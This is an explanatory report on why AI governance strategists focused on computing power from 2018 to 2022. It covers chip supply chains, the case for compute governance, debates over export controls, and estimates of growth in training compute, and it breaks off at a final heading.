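# Why AI governance strategists turned to computing power, 2018–2022

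## What compute is and what the argument for governing it says

Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity for arithmetic needed to build and run an AI system. Between 2018 and 2022, a fairly small set of people, some of them worried about the long-run dangers of AI and some about American national security, came to think that compute was the part of AI that governments could most easily control. Governments have since acted on this idea. The United States restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, in rules it has revised several times, and a year later an executive order required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

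### From arithmetic to data centers

Most current AI systems are neural networks, whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. In training, the developer runs a large body of data through the network and adjusts the weights to find good values for them. Inference is the use of the trained model. *Why AI Chips Matter* (Khan, 2020) gives the example of a network that learns from a set of images and can then classify new ones.

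Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes a few, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Across millions of users, however, running models (inference) takes more computing power in total than training them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

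People count training compute in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a decimal point, and a model's training compute is the total for the whole run. Hardware speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second. As Sastry and colleagues describe it, the 2023 executive order used both measures, applying its reporting rules to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to computing clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running continuously at that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the model threshold. Older texts often use the petaflop/s-day, the number of operations a machine doing 10^15 per second completes in a day, which is a little under 10^20.

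An ordinary processor does its calculations mostly one after another. A neural network needs huge numbers of identical, independent calculations, so a chip that does many at once, and keeps fewer digits of each number, finishes far sooner. In *AI Chips*, CSET's Khan and Mann (2020) use "AI chip" for graphics processing units (GPUs), which were then the usual choice for training, and for two families of more specialized or reprogrammable chips. Khan estimated that specialized design made such chips 10 to 1,000 times more cost-effective for training than ordinary ones, and that the newest manufacturing added at least another factor of ten, mostly because old transistors waste electricity. These estimates show that a developer limited to old chips pays much more for the same result, but not that the result is out of reach. Khan and Mann concluded that it was out of reach for cutting-edge systems,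 where they thought the extra cost and delay made the work "virtually impossible".

The stages of making such a chip matter later in this report because each has its own suppliers. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia first spend a year or more designing the chip, using specialized software and working to the specifications of one particular factory. The factory, or fab, then builds the chip in layers on a disc of silicon. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, describes this process step by step. Machines coat the disc with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask, etch away the material that the pattern leaves exposed, and start again. The process takes hundreds of steps, and one stray particle can ruin a chip.

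Lithography uses light to print a chip's pattern. The most advanced lithography tools use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes them. The previous generation uses deep ultraviolet (DUV). These tools and the other machinery in a fab are called chipmaking equipment. Each generation of the manufacturing process is called a "node" and is named in nanometers, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. Newer nodes have smaller numbers, but the numbers no longer match any actual length on the chip.

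After fabrication, another plant cuts the disc into chips, tests them and packages them, now often together with stacks of fast memory. Manufacturers mount the packaged chips in servers, and a data center operator wires thousands of servers together. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and reportedly trained GPT-4 on 25,000 newer ones. Grunewald and Phenicie mention a planned machine with 400,000. Such machines use a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a 20,000-chip system at Amazon would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

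### The people and the money

Three groups wrote much of the early work on this subject, and one foundation paid for a good deal of it.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began in 2018 under Allan Dafoe, then a professor of international politics at Oxford. By GovAI's account, it grew out of two earlier groups, at Yale and Oxford, and left the university in 2021 to become an independent non-profit. It was first based at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and which closed in April 2024 after years of friction with its faculty.

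OpenAI, the developer of GPT-3 and GPT-4, had its own policy staff. Jack Clark spoke for the company before a House subcommittee in April 2018, and one of the three topics he chose was measuring and forecasting AI (Clark 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). His colleague Miles Brundage had come from the Future of Humanity Institute, according to *Dr. Miles Brundage*, a profile from the Washington think tank CNAS.

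The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 to advise the US government. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded the center. Its *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a grant of $55 million over five years and a concern that the center might draw regulators to AI too early. Two more grants, of $8 million and $38.9 million, followed in 2021. GovAI had received nearly $3 million from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*. Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

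People moved between these organizations. Helen Toner, CSET's first director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy and been an affiliate of GovAI. Clark held a fellowship at CSET and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, according to CSET's page *Jack Clark*. Because the writers in this circle had often talked to one another, texts of theirs that make the same claim about compute are weak evidence for one another.

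### The argument in five premises

The argument got its settled form in February 2024, in the long paper by Sastry and colleagues. It has nineteen authors, led by Girish Sastry of OpenAI, Lennart Heim of GovAI and Haydn Belfield of Cambridge. Put as numbered premises, it runs like this:

1. What an AI system can do depends heavily on the compute behind it.
2. Outsiders can count compute and can notice large amounts of it.
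3. A small number of firms control the supply.
4. Whoever controls the chips can withhold them from particular people.
5. Compute is therefore a better point of intervention than data, algorithms or talent.

Sastry and colleagues use four nouns for the middle of this list: quantifiability and detectability (both in premise 2), supply chain concentration (3) and excludability (4). The first premise is the reason to care about compute, and the next three are meant to show that governing it is feasible. The fifth is really a conclusion, but any case for acting on compute first needs it as a premise. The paper supports it by rating each input on the four properties, and rating the finished model too:

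| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgments, and some are easier to accept than others. A warehouse of chips is clearly easier to find than an algorithm. It is less obvious that compute is more excludable than an unpublished dataset, since a company can keep either one locked up. The paper's argument is that once data gets out, it can be copied for free.

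Between 2018 and 2022, the parts of this argument appeared separately. Clark talked to Congress about measurement. OpenAI published an estimate in May 2018 that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every few months. Khan (2019), in *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States*, wrote about lithography tools that only Dutch and Japanese companies sold. Khan's brief of April 2020 came closest to the full argument. In two pages, Khan ties AI capability to the cost of computation, points out that the United States and its allies dominate chip production, and proposes limiting China's access. The brief does not discuss counting training runs, because its subject was competition between states, not regulation of AI companies. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang, for a 2018 paper, with being among the first to see that compute mattered for governance.

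The 2024 wording has since become a stock phrase. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" as background, then criticizes the policies built on this idea for assuming technical feasibility without demonstrating it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 paper on GovAI's site, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out that several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which had an interest in how AI would be regulated, and call suspicion for that reason healthy.

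### What would make each premise true or false

The claim that capability depends on compute can mean three things. The first is only that more compute gives a better model when the method stays the same. Researchers test this with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and training compute. The second is that the most capable models at any given time are the ones that used the most compute, so a regulator could track them by watching the largest training runs. The third is that a particular dangerous ability takes some minimum number of FLOP, and that this minimum stays the same over the years. A legal threshold written as a fixed number depends on the third claim, which is by far the hardest to defend.

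As training methods improve, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls, by a factor of 3 to 60 every year according to estimates Barnett cites. Barnett writes that compute governance would collapse once someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. Heim and colleagues reply that as long as extra compute keeps improving models, the very best ones will still come from a few rich developers. That is a fair defense of monitoring the most advanced models, but it doesn't address abilities that were at the frontier three years ago and now take far less compute to reproduce.

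Inference poses a different problem, because a developer can sometimes get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer on each question. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that a model trained below a threshold might match models above it this way. In March 2025 he thought the main limit was that many of the techniques hit a plateau. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference may still need large clusters, which a regulator would already be watching. Some systems fall outside premise 1. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed.

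The argument for governing compute assumes that outsiders can measure and detect it. Counting chips and looking up their speed is easy. Counting the FLOP that went into a particular model is a separate job, usually done by the developer, and Sastry and colleagues concede that the methods were not fully standardized in 2024. A data center that draws as much power as a town is hard to hide, but most large data centers hold ordinary hardware, and nobody outside can tell which model is being trained there. The premise therefore holds for hardware if outsiders can find large clusters without the owners' help, but it holds for training runs only if owners or monitoring devices report them. Developers could undermine the premise in both cases by learning to train one model across many small sites.

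How reliably compute must be detected depends on the purpose. A domestic regulator can tolerate missing a few clusters, but two rival states that have agreed to a limit each need to be confident that the other has no significant hidden compute, including at military sites that neither wants to open to inspection. For this reason, Barnett treats mutual verification as a separate problem.

**A few firms control the supply.** This was plainly true in 2024. Sastry and colleagues credit the Taiwanese company TSMC with about 90% of the contract manufacturing at 10 nm and below in 2020, and Nvidia with over 90% of the market for data-center GPUs. Barnett, writing in August 2026, still calls the supply chain extremely concentrated. For a policy to work, the firms must also be in countries that are willing to act together, and the excluded country must be unable to get around the production step they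 control for as long as the policy is supposed to work. Even in 2024, some analysts held that a fab could make high-end chips without EUV tools, at a considerable loss of efficiency. For policy purposes, the premise would be false if a determined government could build its own supply at a price it was willing to pay.

**People can be denied compute.** Whoever has a chip can simply unplug it, and a chip that is busy with one person's work is not available for another's. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the 1970s, when the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, which anyone could copy. Export controls (rules that forbid selling certain goods abroad or require a license for it) depend on a harder kind of denial. A government has to keep chips away from a foreign state that badly wants them, and that state may be able to get the same computing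 power through smugglers or from cloud companies that rent out chips by the hour.

The right test is the absolute number of untracked chips. If 95% of the world's AI chips are in known places, the other 5% may still be enough for a large unmonitored training run, a point Barnett makes about untracked hardware in general. Access to chips also has to be denied before a model is trained. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, so once a model is trained, anyone with a copy needs only a handful of chips to use it.

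**Compute is the better point of intervention.** This premise is a comparison, so it can be true even if the other premises are weak, provided the alternatives are worse, and it can be false even if the other premises are sound. The comparison in the 2024 paper covers the inputs and the trained model, but governments could also regulate how companies use AI or test directly what a model can do. Sastry and colleagues answer that rules on use alone would miss copies running unnoticed on a few machines, and that some harms, such as a design for a pathogen, spread far beyond where the model was run. They are more open to direct tests, because better measurements of capability could allow better-targeted policies than a count of operations.

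Showing that compute is a better target for controls than the alternatives would not settle whether governments ought to control it. Heim and colleagues warn that control over compute can infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments. Compute may also rank first mostly because the alternatives look worse. In 2020 Khan and Mann settled on hardware after setting aside general-purpose software, datasets and algorithms as ineffective targets for controls, so a good part of premise 5 depends on whether they were right about those alternatives.

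## Why chips rather than software, data or talent

When Khan and Mann set aside software, datasets and algorithms in favor of chips in 2020, others had been making the same comparison for two years. Writers on AI risk had not always seen hardware as something to act on. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the subject to a wide readership, Nick Bostrom argued that fast hardware progress was probably undesirable, because it would bring powerful AI sooner and let people build it with less understanding of how it works. But he doubted that anyone could do much about the pace of hardware, and thought effort was better spent elsewhere. Bostrom was considering the speed of the whole industry, while later writers took up the smaller task of deciding which buyers get the chips.

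### Hwang's case for hardware

In March 2018, Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, complained in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that most accounts of AI and society mentioned hardware only to note how much faster it had become. A 2016 White House report, for instance, named powerful computers as one of three causes of recent progress but gave them little further discussion. Hwang thought hardware deserved attention as something governments could control. He wrote that it is more centralized than software and data, and easier to monitor and govern.

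He made that comparison in one sentence, but much of the paper supports it. Nvidia had nearly 73% of the GPU market in the third quarter of 2017, and TSMC had 59% of the world's contract chipmaking in 2016. American law already required a government review before computers above a set processing speed could be exported to certain countries, so officials had some experience controlling hardware.

Hwang also expected training and use to happen increasingly on different hardware. Specialized chips were making it possible to run a trained model on a phone or a camera, while training still required a data center and the money to own or rent one. Once a model runs on its user's own device, no cloud company can notice misuse and cut it off. If the manufacturer has wired the model into the chip, fixing a flaw may mean replacing the chip. Regulators might therefore place more duties on developers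 before their models spread. This resembles the later argument for monitoring large training runs, although Hwang worried mostly about surveillance, lost jobs and rivalry between the United States and China.

The paper also argues that compute can substitute for data and talent. Newcomers could not break into machine learning, in Hwang's view, because they lacked data and could not hire from the small pool of people able to design good systems. With enough compute, a firm with no historical records of farm machinery can simulate the machinery and train on the simulation, and a program can learn a game by playing against itself. In meta-learning, a computer searches for a good network design, which is otherwise a job for an expert. If this is right, withholding data or experts from a rival with plenty of chips achieves less than it seems to.

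Hwang also warned that new methods might reduce the need for compute, and with it the usefulness of compute to anyone trying to govern AI. Researchers were working on methods that learn from a handful of examples ("one-shot learning") and methods that carry knowledge from one domain into another ("transfer learning"). Dependence on hardware and worry about reliable access to it might push people to develop these methods faster. Hwang didn't name export controls as the source of the worry, but a government that restricts chips creates it. He also mentioned that federated learning, in which many scattered processors train one model together, could make training less dependent on big facilities. He thought these methods might matter only in particular domains and that large amounts of compute would probably stay necessary, but he wanted policy to allow for a change in these assumptions.

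Early in 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known Chinese startup, produced a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 at what looked like a fraction of the compute cost. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how critics of American chip controls took this as evidence that frontier AI doesn't require huge quantities of the best hardware. The model is fair evidence that better methods can reduce the compute needed, and a company short of chips has every reason to look for them. But it is weaker evidence that chips have stopped mattering, because firms with far more chips can use the same methods, and o1 itself gave better answers when it had more time to compute.

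### The case against controlling software and data

Meanwhile, the US Commerce Department was considering export controls on AI software. In November 2018 it asked for comments on controls for "emerging technologies". *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung et al., 2021) counts fourteen categories on the department's list. The longest entry, for AI, included neural networks, computer vision, speech recognition, machine translation, game playing and AI chips. The department received 245 comments, many of them hostile. Ed Black, the head of a computer industry association who had once worked on export controls in government, called the proposal "very broad" (*The Pitfalls of Trying to Curb Artificial Intelligence Exports*, World Politics Review).

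In a letter of January 10, 2019, CSET's director, Jason Matheny, argued that AI software is a poor target for controls, partly because people can easily steal it or pass it on, and partly because it is hard to define in law (Matheny 2019). He thought it impractical to list all the principles, algorithms, models, architectures, weights and datasets that make up the non-hardware side of AI. Under a vague rule, he argued, conscientious researchers would share less than the law allowed, while the brazen would exploit the vagueness. He was nearly as doubtful about controlling chip designs, which are also information and which many people know how to produce. He recommended controls on chipmaking machines, which were expensive, delicate and easy to define, but not on the chips themselves.

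Much of the letter concerns damage to the United States rather than the difficulty of enforcement. American companies funded most of the country's AI research from profits that export restrictions would cut. Small firms would find compliance hardest. More than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants, and Fischer and colleagues explain that under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States counts as exporting it to that colleague's country. Controls on software therefore also restrict who may work together. Matheny expected fewer good researchers to come, some to leave, and other countries' companies to gain.

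A year later, Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (CSET, 2020) added a distinction the letter had lacked, between general-purpose and application-specific AI software. General-purpose software includes the libraries that programmers use to build models for particular applications. Companies give these libraries away because outside programmers improve them for free, new employees already know them, and the companies can sell other products that work with them. They therefore won't spend much money on stopping piracy. Flynn compared restricting the libraries to having American researchers mail one another encyclopedias while the rest of the world used Wikipedia. The restrictions would also come as Beijing was planning billions of dollars in subsidies for its own AI industry.

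He was more open to controls on finished tools. Companies spend a lot on building specialized systems and earn money by selling them, so they guard these products anyway. Existing rules covered software for policing and surveillance, and the munitions list covered data with military uses. Both men thought that controls aimed at censorship and mass surveillance might even improve the government's relations with AI researchers, many of whom disliked helping authoritarian governments. Those relations needed improving, since Google had recently withdrawn from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, after its employees protested.

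The argument is strong for open-source libraries, since nobody can recall code that is already on many computers. It is much weaker for data. Neither text gives datasets more than a few words of their own, and arguments about openness don't apply to a dataset that its owner has never published.

### The AI triad, and the people it leaves out

Ben Buchanan, then at CSET, gave a different reason to pass over data. Buchanan (2020), *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, in Foreign Affairs, broke AI down into a "triad" of data, algorithms and computing power. He argued that policymakers talked constantly about data, which they compared to oil, and about algorithms, but treated compute as a boring commodity. Yet China did well in both data and algorithms, because its bureaucracy collected enormous amounts of information and its technology companies had made real progress on methods. It depended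 on foreigners for chips, and the United States and its allies could use that dependence to their advantage.

Buchanan's main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced that May. It had almost a trillion words of training data and 175 billion weights. Both figures attracted attention, but Buchanan wrote that the data and weights would have been useless without the compute, which came to 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10^23 operations. This is true, but chips are also useless without data or a training method, so their dependence on each other doesn't single out compute. Compute differs because America's friends controlled its supply but not the supply of data. That makes the triad an argument about leverage between states, and much less useful to a regulator in Washington who is worried about an American laboratory.

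Buchanan later worked on AI in the Biden White House. In late 2025, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he said that in 2021 he couldn't prove that compute was central to AI, but that events had since confirmed his view. He helped put the chip controls in place, so he is not a neutral judge. Even if he is right about compute, it doesn't follow that controlling software is hopeless.

The triad has no place for people. The Oxford review of March 2021 does. Fischer and colleagues, a group at GovAI whose authors included Allan Dafoe and CSET's Saif Khan, went through ten powers that the US government already had and ranked them by how likely it was to use each on AI for reasons of national security. They thanked both Matheny and Flynn for comments, so their review is not an independent check on CSET's view. Nor did they rank the powers by how well they would work. Seven of the ten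 bear on the choice between chips, software and talent:

| What the power acts on | Power | Judgment in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, chipmaking equipment, some software | Export controls | Already in use; further use likely |
| Chip and AI companies | Limits on foreign investment | Already in use; further use likely |
| People | Stricter visa vetting | In limited use; further use plausible |
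| People | Easier visas | Major reforms unlikely |
| Research results | Secrecy orders on patent applications | Extensive use highly unlikely outside a crisis |
| Research results | Voluntary screening before publication | Unlikely without a large rise in security concerns |
| Research results | Automatic classification of a whole subject | Very unlikely without a large rise in security concerns |

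The powers over research results rank lowest, for reasons much like Matheny's. A secrecy order covers only patent applications, while AI researchers put new work online almost at once. The government had arranged for papers in cryptography and biotechnology to be screened, but AI researchers were too numerous, too international and too eager to publish first for that to work. Automatic classification comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. The government had paid for nuclear research and kept it secret from the start, whereas private companies did most of the leading work in AI and would probably sue or move abroad if their work were classified this way.

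Talent policy is difficult because the two available options, keeping foreign researchers out and letting more in, work against each other. Consular officers could refuse visas to people who might carry technology home, and a May 2020 order suspended or limited visas for Chinese researchers with certain military ties. These restrictions may stop some espionage, but they also keep American companies and universities from hiring people they want. Letting more researchers in would strengthen American industry and take talent away from a rival, though a few might pass on what they learned. Chips don't present quite the same problem, because a company that can't sell a scarce chip to one customer can often sell it to another, whereas a researcher turned away at the border may go to work for a competitor.

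American policy had already moved toward controlling chips, in line with the theory. By early 2021 export controls reached across much of the chip supply chain, and presidents had blocked several Chinese attempts to buy chip companies. The Commerce Department had imposed new controls on only one narrow kind of AI software from the 2018 list, for analyzing geospatial imagery. Oddly, it controlled some reprogrammable chips strictly but GPUs, the main chips for training AI, only minimally.

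The review acknowledged that its rankings reflected conditions at the time, and one of them was soon out of date. The review said it was difficult to imagine why the government would apply the Defense Production Act to AI. That 1950 law lets the president direct private industry, and President Biden relied on it in 2023 when he ordered developers to report their largest training runs.

### Companies learned to keep their models to themselves

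The libraries that programmers use to build models are still as open as Matheny and Flynn described, but trained models have become less open. In 2019 OpenAI at first held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, and Flynn cited the outcry among researchers as a sign of how badly they would react to restrictions. Even so, leading American developers now mostly keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access over the internet, and in 2026 they released some models only to selected users.

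Flynn's reasoning explains this fairly well. He expected firms to give away general tools and guard specific products, because those products cost a lot to make and earn money directly. But he wrongly assumed that a trained system would always be good for only one task. GPT-3 came out three months after his brief and could answer trivia questions, fix grammar and write stories. Such a model is both a general tool and an expensive product, so its owner has good reason to guard it.

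Several of the old objections to controlling software therefore no longer apply to frontier models. A regulator can specify the file that contains a particular model's weights, whereas a rule about "neural networks" would be far too vague. Limiting the export of those weights would be only a small burden on the owner, who already guards them. A government worried about a model at home can also go directly to the handful of companies that have one, without interfering in the chip trade. As late as February 2024, Sastry and colleagues still described data, algorithms and trained models together as inherently difficult to control. Their table gives trained models a medium rating for excludability, which seems more accurate.

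But a company's decision to withhold its own model doesn't give a government the power to withhold models in general. No American agency can stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights, and nobody can recall them afterward. New York University's Development Research Institute, in *360° View*, describes the two countries as making opposite bets, with Washington restricting chips and Beijing encouraging openness in models. Open models trail the best closed ones, so secrecy delays others only until open models catch up. Models are also much easier to steal than hardware, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once, while a smuggler has to move every chip.

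Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't keep the method secret. OpenAI never published o1's weights, yet DeepSeek had a comparable model within months. Rhodium Group thought rivals were bound to follow quickly once OpenAI had shown that more computing time produced better answers. Whoever steals a model or works out how to build one still needs chips, a few to run it privately and a great many to serve millions of customers or train its successor. The case for focusing on chips therefore still holds, but on narrower grounds than in 2019 and 2020, because owners could control their software as long as they wanted to and nobody stole it. Governments, however, had little say over foreign owners.

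The Biden administration eventually tried to control exports of AI models. These controls were still among its pending proposals in December 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). The next month it adopted a rule that required a license to export the weights of the most advanced models, unless the developer had published them. The Commerce Department defined the most advanced models by training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, which avoided Matheny's problem of definition. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule.

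## Growth in training compute, measured in 2018 and remeasured since

A rule that applies above 10^26 operations works only if someone can count them. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, and Danny Hernandez did a lot to popularize such counts while at OpenAI. Their OpenAI blog post *AI and compute* (May 16, 2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Under Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for progress in chips, a doubling takes about two years.

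### How Amodei and Hernandez counted

"AI and Compute" covered fifteen systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate. The earliest was AlexNet, a 2012 program for classifying images that set off the rush into large neural networks. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017 to play the board game Go, used the most compute.

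"AI and Compute" estimated a system's training compute in one of two ways. If the system's paper described the network in enough detail, the estimate was the number of operations needed to process one training example, multiplied by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. Otherwise, it was the number of chips multiplied by each chip's rated speed, the days of training, and the share of the rated speed that the chips probably achieved, which was usually assumed to be a third for GPUs.

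AlexNet's developers reported training it on two graphics cards for five to six days. Each card was rated at 0.00158 petaflop/s, so the chip-time method gives:

2 chips × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days

OpenAI gave two estimates of the computation used to train AlexNet, 0.0058 and 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, both about 5 × 10^17 operations. The lower estimate is a direct count of the arithmetic. Classifying one image takes 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each counted as two operations. Training on an image takes about three times as much arithmetic as classifying it, because the computer also has to work backward through the network to calculate how to change the weights. The training run made 90 passes through 1.2 million images.

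The post gives both estimates for five systems, in petaflop/s-days:

| System | Task | Counting operations | Chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Images | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | Translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | Images | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| Deep Speech 2 | Speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | Designing networks | 22 | 31 |

The two columns differ by at most about 40%. Some other entries were rougher. For Google's 2016 translation system, Amodei and Hernandez multiplied the chip-time figure by about 32, a compromise between 10 and 100, because the production version had trained on far more data. Overall, they aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

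Errors of that size hardly matter here, because compute grew about 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That is slightly more than 18 doublings (a factor of 262,144) in about 61 months, or one every 3.4 months. If the 300,000 were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would still be between 3.1 and 3.7 months, but the choice of systems affects it much more.

### What they concluded

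Amodei and Hernandez started from the three inputs that Buchanan later called the triad. They found data and algorithms hard to track but called compute "unusually quantifiable". This was an early, modest form of the claim that outsiders can count compute. The two estimated compute from published papers and checked most of their estimates with the people who had done the training.

OpenAI's 2018 analysis "AI and Compute" measured the compute used to train each model rather than the size of the largest data center, because compute per model seemed most likely to track how powerful the best models were. In many areas, more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. "AI and Compute" therefore argued that it was worth preparing for systems far beyond those of 2018, and urged people to start addressing safety and malicious use at once.

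"AI and Compute" noted that huge amounts of compute sometimes only expose the weaknesses of current algorithms, and that researchers were still getting important results with modest amounts. It also acknowledged that the past trend could not show how long the growth would last. But it argued that it would be a mistake to be confident that the growth would stop soon, since the hardware for the largest runs cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

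The post's 2019 addendum, by Girish Sastry, Jack Clark and two colleagues, extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling about every two years until 2012. It advised policymakers to consider more funding for academic AI research, which was getting expensive. Neither the post nor the addendum proposed controlling compute, but the same measurements were later used to argue for it, partly by the same people. Sastry was a lead author of the 2024 paper on compute governance, and CNAS's *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), a commentary on that paper, opens with a 350-million-fold increase in compute over 13 years. That is a doubling every five and a half months, much slower than the 2018 figure.

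### A larger sample and a slower trend

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) found slower growth than OpenAI had. It used OpenAI's two methods to estimate the training compute of 123 milestone systems, eight times as many as OpenAI had covered. Compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Over five years, doubling every six months means growth of about 1,000-fold, while OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months means about 200,000-fold.

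The larger sample alone doesn't explain the gap. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2. OpenAI had measured its own period fairly well. Growth after 2017 was somewhat slower, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Both figures are shorter than the 5.7 months that the same systems give for the whole period, because the fitted line for the first half ends at about 10^21 operations, while the line for the second half starts at 5 × 10^19. A few very large systems, including AlphaGo Zero, came at the end of OpenAI's period, where they steepen a trendline the most, and the typical system that followed was much smaller.

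Sevilla and colleagues preferred to split the data into two groups. In their account, a few companies began spending far more than usual from late 2015, and the compute of their large-scale systems doubled about every 10 months, while that of ordinary systems kept doubling about every six. They thought OpenAI had mixed the two groups. Outside cost estimates give their account some support, putting AlphaGo Zero at $35 million and GPT-3, nearly three years later, at $4.6 million. But the large-scale group had only 16 systems, and Sevilla and colleagues first chose them by eye and were not confident that the distinction was real. Alex Lyzhov, whose 2021 analysis they cite, took the same lull to mean that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years from 2018 to 2020.

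All of these estimates leave out low-profile commercial systems, and they count only the final training run, not the failed and experimental runs before it.

### When the money would run out

In July 2018, Ryan Carey estimated how long anyone could pay for the growth OpenAI had found. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey 2018) used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure in the first version of OpenAI's post. Compute was getting ten times cheaper only every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. The largest technology companies could spend up to perhaps $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, which would fund the growth for 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government could fund it for five or six years by spending 1% of GDP, roughly the Manhattan Project's peak share.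 Even hardware a thousand times cheaper than expected would add only three or four years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had just told a House committee that the company expected the growth to continue for five years with existing hardware technology, which Carey called a bold prediction.

*AI and Compute*, a January 2022 CSET brief (Lohn and Musser 2022), repeated the projection using Google's cloud prices, about $450 per petaflop/s-day. On OpenAI's trendline, a single training run would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson, about $13 billion, by May 2023. By October 2024 it would cost more than a year of the Apollo program, about $450 billion when scaled to today's economy, and by June 2026 more than US GDP. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, faster than it had recently, the last date would move only to May 2027.

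Chips would run out at about the same time, because by December 2025 one training run would need every AI chip in every data center for three years. Lohn and Musser's count of those chips was rough, but the trendline rises about tenfold a year, so a tenfold error would move the date by only about a year.

They suspected, correctly, that the trend had already broken. GPT-3 took less than a fifth of the compute that the line predicted for its release date. The line passes one million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021. Extended to July 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4, it reaches about 5 × 10^29 operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps the main public database of training runs, estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, a thousandth of that.

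Lohn and Musser were much less right about what would follow. They expected progress to come more from better algorithms and specialized applications, and advised policymakers to focus on attracting talent instead of simply outspending rivals on compute. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI*, from a later study, also describes growth slowing at the start of the 2020s and little demand for the largest models. Growth had fallen below the earlier trend, which could not have lasted long, but it was still enormous. Epoch estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took almost 70 times the compute of GPT-3, and that Grok 4 took over 20 times the compute of GPT-4.

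Companies were also willing to spend more than either forecast had allowed for, though not on single runs. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the largest cloud companies will spend $770 billion on capital in 2026, well above the Apollo figure that Lohn and Musser had used as a yardstick, but that money pays for many data centers. According to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Amodei expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024 and up to $10 billion on one within two more years. Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training all its models in 2025, about a fifth of Carey's ceiling for one experiment.

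Carey also calculated that the trend, if it held, would within 3.5 years pass about 6 × 10^26 operations, his middle estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for eighteen years. Grok 4 came close after seven years. Carey meant the figure as a rough milestone for human-level AI if the learning algorithm was as efficient as a person's, and nobody has shown that current algorithms are.

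### The latest estimates and the closed models

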